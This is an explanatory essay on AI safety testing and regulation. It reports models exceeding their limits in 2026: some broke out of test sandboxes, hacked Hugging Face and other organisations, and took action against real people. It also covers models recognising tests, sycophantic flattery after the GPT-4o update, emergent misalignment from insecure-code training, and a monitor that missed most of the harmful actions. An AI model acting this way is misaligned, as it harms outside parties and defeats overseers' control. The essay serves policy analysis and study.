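In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), six leading models answered the same safety questions directly and through three kinds of surrounding software, giving 60,112 scored answers. Two of the three kinds changed the average safety score by less than two percentage points. The third, which splits a question into parts and combines the answers, lowered it by 7.3 points.

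Part of that drop may come from the change in question format, because the splitting removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions. In a separate experiment, changing the format alone moved scores by about 5 to 20 points. The effect also varied widely between models. On questions that test whether a model tells users what they want to hear, the third design lowered the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Meta's Llama 4 by 18.8. A developer therefore can't just correct its test results by the average effect, and Gringras concludes that testers have to test each configuration separately.

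Extra training, called fine-tuning, can weaken a model's safeguards even when the new data is harmless. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that training on ordinary medical, legal or coding material can make a model comply with requests it used to refuse. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compared a small model with a version that had extra medical training. The medical version did worse on every safety-related measure, by 39 per cent on one and 83 per cent on another. This is only one pair of models, but the result gives hospitals a reason to question the assumption that a medical model is safer.

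The original developer can't test every version its customers will make. Seth and colleagues argue that whoever fine-tuned the model is usually best placed to measure the damage, but that may be a small firm with no safety staff.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from real use could behave well only in the test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked which came from tests. It labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of the records from each type of traditional test as tests, but only 5.38 per cent of those from real use. The model often recognised tests from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

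A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested during the test itself. In tests designed to reveal deception or cheating, GPT-5.2 wrote in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of samples that it was being evaluated, compared with 0.018 per cent in real conversations. These figures could be too low, because a model may not write down everything that affects its answer.

Neither measurement shows how much better the model behaved as a result. A model might also behave worse in a test if it treats the test as a harmless exercise and takes risks it would avoid in real use. The test would then overstate how dangerous the model is.

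Replaying real conversations removes most of the clues that a model is being tested. On all three of the researchers' measures of test awareness, the replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real use. Outsiders would find the method much harder to apply because developers hold the best conversations. With WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. An independent auditor could still learn something useful about ordinary chat, though the researchers tested this only on OpenAI's models.

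### Long use and many agents

Most tests are short, but an agent may work for hours and a user may return to the same chatbot for months. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing something harmful at each step, the chance of at least one harmful action in a test of 50 steps is 5 per cent. In a job of 2,000 steps it is 86 per cent, even though the risk at each step is the same.

The problem may well get worse, because early mistakes affect later steps. A chatbot that remembers past conversations could keep reinforcing a user's false belief. Many agents working together could pass errors to one another. Qiao and colleagues argue that risks accumulate and amplify one another across tools, organisations and social networks.

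There is much less measured evidence here than for elicitation. In Gringras's experiment, software that combined several agents lowered the average safety score by only 0.8 points, but the questions were short and the agents had no lasting effect on anything outside the test. Williams and colleagues found in early trials that simulating several turns of a conversation didn't meaningfully improve their forecasts. These results suggest that short tests may be adequate for ordinary questions and answers, but they don't cover an agent that works overnight with access to a company's files.

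### Abilities that appear unexpectedly

Developers often try to predict a large model's abilities by testing smaller models. In 2022 Jason Wei, then at Google, and colleagues argued that some abilities can't be predicted this way. They called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so extending the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. On three-digit addition, for example, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, but scores rose sharply in larger versions.

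In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University replied that the choice of metric caused most of these jumps. Suppose a test counts a ten-digit answer as correct only if every digit is right, and that errors in the digits are independent:

| Accuracy on each digit | Ten-digit answers fully correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

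The model improves steadily on each digit, but its score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. The Stanford researchers found that more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities in one large collection of tasks appeared under two metrics. One required an exact match, and the other gave credit only if the model rated the right option highest.

The reply explains many of the jumps, but probably not all. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported that on some tasks models did no better than guessing until their general skill at predicting text passed a certain point, even with smoother metrics. Researchers therefore still dispute how many jumps would remain under a better metric.

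The strict metric can be the right one for a safety test. A person who gets nine of ten steps right in growing a virus still has no virus, so the danger can rise suddenly even if the underlying skill improves smoothly. The 2023 reply implies that the San Francisco company should also score each step separately, which could give it an earlier warning, but only for tasks it has thought of testing.

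Some surprises concern a model's behaviour rather than its skill. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but its answers to questions unrelated to programming also began to include violent or illegal advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers to 20 per cent of a selected set of questions, while the original model gave none.

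The rate was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1 and almost zero for weaker models, so a developer that had tried the same training on a weaker model would have had little warning. The effect did not appear when the user in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues suspect that the apparent intention behind the flawed code matters more than the code itself, which few testers would have guessed in advance.

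### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran many tests on an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and still missed a fault that users noticed within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of what happened.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive eagerness to please).

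Before release, the results of OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and no release test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the trial users had responded well.

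The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

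The main problem was that OpenAI used people's approval to judge a model whose fault was seeking approval. A worse fault could therefore produce a better result, and a larger trial would not have fixed this. In its first statement, quoted on its user forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company also admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. For example, a user may enjoy being told that a bad plan is brilliant but regret it a month later.

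OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a release even when the numbers look good. It also promised to give more weight to testers' impressions, let some volunteers try certain models early, and announce even small updates. These changes address this fault fairly directly. Letting a tester's unease delay a launch is probably the most useful change, since it could also help with a fault that no one has yet learned to measure.

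### Harm during testing

The 2026 incidents happened before or outside any release. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The models reached systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Axios (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026).

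Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It later found a fourth. In all four, the company had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

In a separate incident at UK AISI, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says its agents took sustained action against real people, beyond what their task required.

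In its September assessment of the four incidents, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release checks had not led it to expect misconduct this serious. The models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic had never tested models on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It then built one, in which Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time.

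At a rate that high, ten trials would almost certainly have revealed the problem. The tests missed it because nobody had thought of the situation. Two newer models still took such actions about 30 per cent of the time, although only after stating that the environment was simulated. It was simulated, so the result doesn't show what they would do in a real system.

Anthropic also had a weak warning. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, one without certain exercises meant to teach the model its limits. The version without them did slightly worse on tests of its conduct, but the gap was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version much easier to work with, so Anthropic chose it. The company now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. As with GPT-4o, clear evidence that people liked the model outweighed a weak sign of trouble.

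Monitoring during a test can limit the damage if the test goes wrong, but it can also fail. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews records afterwards, flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, because the model's written reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports from UK AISI's tests that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

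A risk assessment that is due by release day comes too late for harm of this kind, though the duties on internal use described earlier may cover some of it. Developers also need to assess the risk of the test itself, particularly because they often switch off a model's safeguards to see its full ability. After its incident, UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they run. By October it could resume most of its work. It had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, so the tighter controls may make its tests less realistic.

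## What can the law ask for when the risk cannot be measured?

A law can still be useful when nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk. It can require developers to argue that a model is safe, publish what they know, pay for any damage it causes, or release it in stages and keep checking it. Each approach has serious supporters. California began considering compulsory safety standards less than a year after its disclosure law took effect. All four approaches depend on learning from incidents, but so far the public has learned of the most important ones mainly because companies chose to disclose them.

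### The dilemma of control

Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, described a "dilemma of control". When a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify particular rules. By the time the harms are clear, the technology is often too deeply embedded in the economy to control easily. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that early technologies keep changing, and that their effects become evident only as people deploy them at scale. For example, a hospital can easily refuse a nurse-ranking program before buying it. Five years later, it may know exactly how the program fails, but it may also have dismissed the recruiters who could replace it.

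Recent reports call a similar problem the "evidence dilemma". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. This adds to Collingridge's dilemma the worry that early rules can also be hard to change.

### Make the developer show that the model is safe

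When evidence is missing, what happens to a model depends on who has the burden of proof. It is released if officials must prove that it is dangerous, and delayed if the developer must prove that it is safe. The best argument for putting the burden on developers is that they have the model, the test records and the money to find out more. The licence that the MONITOR Act proposes would put the burden on them.

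The developer could meet the burden with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further than most laws by supporting a requirement for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company treats full safety cases as a long-term aim and admits they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

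Suppose the San Francisco company wants to sell access to its virus-growing model. The simplest safety case would be what *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) calls an "inability" argument, that the model lacks the ability to cause harm. The company's own tests rule that out, so it has to rely on its safeguards:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | A novice has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the help needed to grow the virus |
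| Argument | The novice needs three separate answers. A filter stops nine in ten such questions, and the company closes an account after one blocked question. The chance of getting all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 |
| Evidence | Hired testers asked 2,000 such questions, and the filter stopped 1,800 |

The claim could be false even if the evidence is accurate. The multiplication assumes that getting one question past the filter doesn't make it easier to get the next one past, but an attacker who finds wording that works once can probably use it again, which would make the chance of success closer to 1 in 10. Even if the multiplication were right, an attacker who opened 100 accounts would have about a 10 per cent chance of success. A reviewer can spot both faults because the company wrote down its reasoning, which it would not have had to do if it only reported a test score.

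Not every safety case gives reviewers that opportunity. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published example that offers evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but no argument connecting the two. They also object that AI safety cases usually begin once the model is finished. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development, not just because test flights don't crash.

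Their most serious warning is about "paper safety", where a safety case merely confirms what its writers already believe. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing its safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. A developer whose previous five models caused no disaster could easily make the same assumption about the sixth.

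Another objection, which *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) acknowledges, is that safety cases may not provide enough confidence in a reasonable time, and that they could delay releases or lead companies to ignore their commitments. The paper replies that a clear argument is useful even if it falls short of full confidence. That answer works well for a voluntary policy but less well for a licence, where an official has to say yes or no. The official could, however, give different answers for different uses, for example by letting vaccine laboratories use the virus-growing model while refusing a general release.

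### Require disclosure now and set limits later

California's SB 53 takes a different approach to missing evidence. According to Singer and colleagues, the law is meant to generate evidence about AI risks for later policies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of points on which AI researchers widely agree, also asks policymakers for reporting by frontier developers that generates evidence. If disclosure works, it eases Collingridge's dilemma, because legislators learn about the harms while rules are still fairly easy to make.

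Critics reply that companies can disclose a danger and carry on. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 19 other organisations told Senate leaders that transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards (ARI 2026). They wanted the government, not the companies, to set them. Companies also decide what to measure, so if the San Francisco company never tests its model on failed virus cultures, it has nothing to disclose about them.

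Supporters of disclosure can point out that limits were always supposed to follow, and California's record partly supports this. In September, California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cited apparent attempts to use AI to make biological weapons and AI agents that had worked to defeat security measures. In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations for baseline standards set by the state, independent testing from training to deployment, and emergency shutdown powers. The recommendations would also let the state cap the use of AI to design its own successors without human input.

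These are only recommendations, but they came ten and a half months after SB 53 took effect, which is quick for a government. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company now wants a stricter version of SB 53. This is a success for the law, but it did not require a report of the incident that did most to change opinion.

### Make someone pay for the harm

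Liability doesn't require officials to estimate the risk. A developer that expects to pay for the damage has a reason to use everything it knows, including what it would never tell a regulator. Compulsory insurance would add an outsider with money at stake, the insurer, which could charge careless developers more or refuse to cover them. Colorado, which moved from requiring assessments to requiring notice and appeal, relies partly on the same incentive.

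The main objection to relying on liability is that no company could pay for a catastrophe, so the threat of damages fails to deter the worst harms. In response, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts add punitive damages in cases of smaller harm where the same conduct could have caused an uninsurable disaster.

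In the earlier example, the virus-growing model created a 1 in 10 chance each year of a laboratory accident that killed five people and a 1 in 1,000 chance of an epidemic that killed two million. At $8.75 million per life, the epidemic would do $17.5 trillion of damage, or $17.5 billion a year on average. The accident would happen about once in ten years, so to make the company bear that cost through lawsuits over the accident, a court would have to award $175 billion each time, on top of about $44 million in ordinary damages for the five deaths.

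The proposal would give companies a strong reason to prevent small accidents that warn of larger ones. But the court would need the figure of 1 in 1,000, and nobody can make that kind of estimate reliably. If the true chance were 1 in 100,000, the right award would be $1.75 billion. The court would at least have a real accident to study, unlike a regulator assessing the risk before release.

Insurers have a similar problem because they usually set prices from past claims. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists estimating risks for insurance among the uses of incident data, so insurance would work better alongside compulsory incident reporting. Politics is another obstacle. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that California weakened SB 53 after industry lobbying and dropped liability provisions.

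### Release in stages and keep assessing

Collingridge advised making reversible decisions instead of trying to predict a technology's effects. For a frontier model, this means starting with few users and little access, and expanding only if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes moving from isolated research environments to closely monitored internal use and then to external release. The voluntary access in the June 2026 executive order also works in stages, with the government receiving a model before "trusted partners" do.

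Drug trials are the familiar comparison. The numbers below are typical for the United States, and the matches with AI are rough:

| Drug trial | People | Closest stage for a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1, safety and dose | 20 to 100 | The developer's own staff |
| Phase 2, effect and side effects | Up to several hundred | Government testers and selected partners |
| Phase 3, larger comparison | 300 to 3,000 | Limited public release |
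| Phase 4, monitoring after approval | Thousands or more | General release |

If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, researchers can be 95 per cent confident that it affects no more than about 1 patient in 1,000. A staged release can provide similar evidence about ordinary faults, such as bad medical advice. It provides much less evidence about misuse, because a company gives early access to partners it trusts not to attack anyone. If vaccine researchers had access for a year and none carried out a biological attack, that would be very little evidence of what the public might do.

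A small first stage also limits the damage from a drug better than the damage from a model. A bad drug mostly harms the people who take it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that in the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI's models carried out more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, during a test with no public users. A drug also keeps the same formula between trial phases, while developers retrain models and customers add tools. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI commits under EU rules to consider whether its model reports need updating at least every six months. It must also revise a report if further training changes the model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk.

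Drug companies also need a regulator's permission to sell a new drug, whereas AI developers mostly decide for themselves when to move to the next stage. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the American stages also lack public criteria for becoming a trusted partner, and that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the standards independently.

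The hardest objection to staged release is that some steps can't be reversed. Withdrawing a model doesn't delete downloaded copies or stop an epidemic it helped start. A law could address this by putting the irreversible steps last and requiring the most evidence for them. That would justify stricter rules for publishing a model's weights than for selling access to it.

### Duties that continue after release

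The EU's AI Act already includes monitoring duties. Article 72 requires developers of high-risk systems to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on how each system performs throughout its life. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents. For hiring and credit systems, these duties will have little practical effect before December 2027, because they depend on the classification of high-risk systems, which has been postponed.

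Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare the definitions and several of the deadlines:

| Rule | What the developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
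| California, SB 53 | Stolen or altered model weights, or loss of control, causing death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by its model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York, from January 2027 | The same incidents as California | 72 hours |

New York's shorter deadline helps officials respond to an emergency, but a company may know very little about the cause after three days. The definitions of what must be reported matter more than the deadlines. If a hospital in Berlin discovered in 2028 that its ranking program unlawfully marked down women, the software firm would probably have to report it within 15 days, but the frontier laws of California and New York would not cover it.

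Somebody also has to notice the harm. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. But a rejected nurse can't report a pattern that is visible only in the hospital's records.

### The incident California's law missed

The Hugging Face breach showed how much the American definitions leave out. OpenAI had switched off its models' safeguards to measure how well the models could hack. The models found a previously unknown flaw in an internal service, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to their test. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own models.

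California said the incident did not meet the threshold for a compulsory report, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). KQED adds that the law expressly excludes this kind of safety evaluation, but that exclusion applies only to the category on deception, and only to evaluations designed to elicit the deception. The other categories require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and nobody was hurt. Reporting could therefore also be optional if a model broke into a hospital's systems but happened to disconnect no patients.

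Aviation and other dangerous industries learn a great deal from near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found no instrument that imposes a binding duty to report them. The EU's Code of Practice defines near misses, but the developer first decides whether one has materially undermined its case that the model's risk is acceptable. If it has, the AI Office will probably first learn of it from an updated framework or model report.

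GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends compulsory reports of near misses, including those during training, testing and internal use, and independent investigations of the serious ones. It also recommends specifying which data developers must preserve. Companies may resist because a candid report can become evidence in a lawsuit. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting developers from liability that arises from taking part in reporting. Broad protection would conflict with the case for liability. A narrower rule could bar victims from using the report in court while still letting them sue over the harm.

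### Have incident reports improved any later assessment?

OpenAI's voluntary disclosure of the Hugging Face breach led Anthropic to search its own test records, where it found incidents it had missed, and to build a new test based on them. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. The breach was one reason, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites early evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's critical threshold for hacking ability.

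No compulsory report is publicly known to have improved a later assessment yet. That doesn't prove the reports are useless, because California's go to the state, not the public, and the law has been in force for less than a year. In Europe, OpenAI notified the authorities about Hugging Face, but GovAI notes that EU rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons between developers. A second developer could therefore repeat the first one's mistake even if both complied with the law.

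Starting in 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the governor and legislature yearly reports on incidents. The statute, reproduced by Counsel Stack, bars the office from including information that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The reports may therefore give legislators the number of incidents but omit the technical details that would help another developer design a better test.
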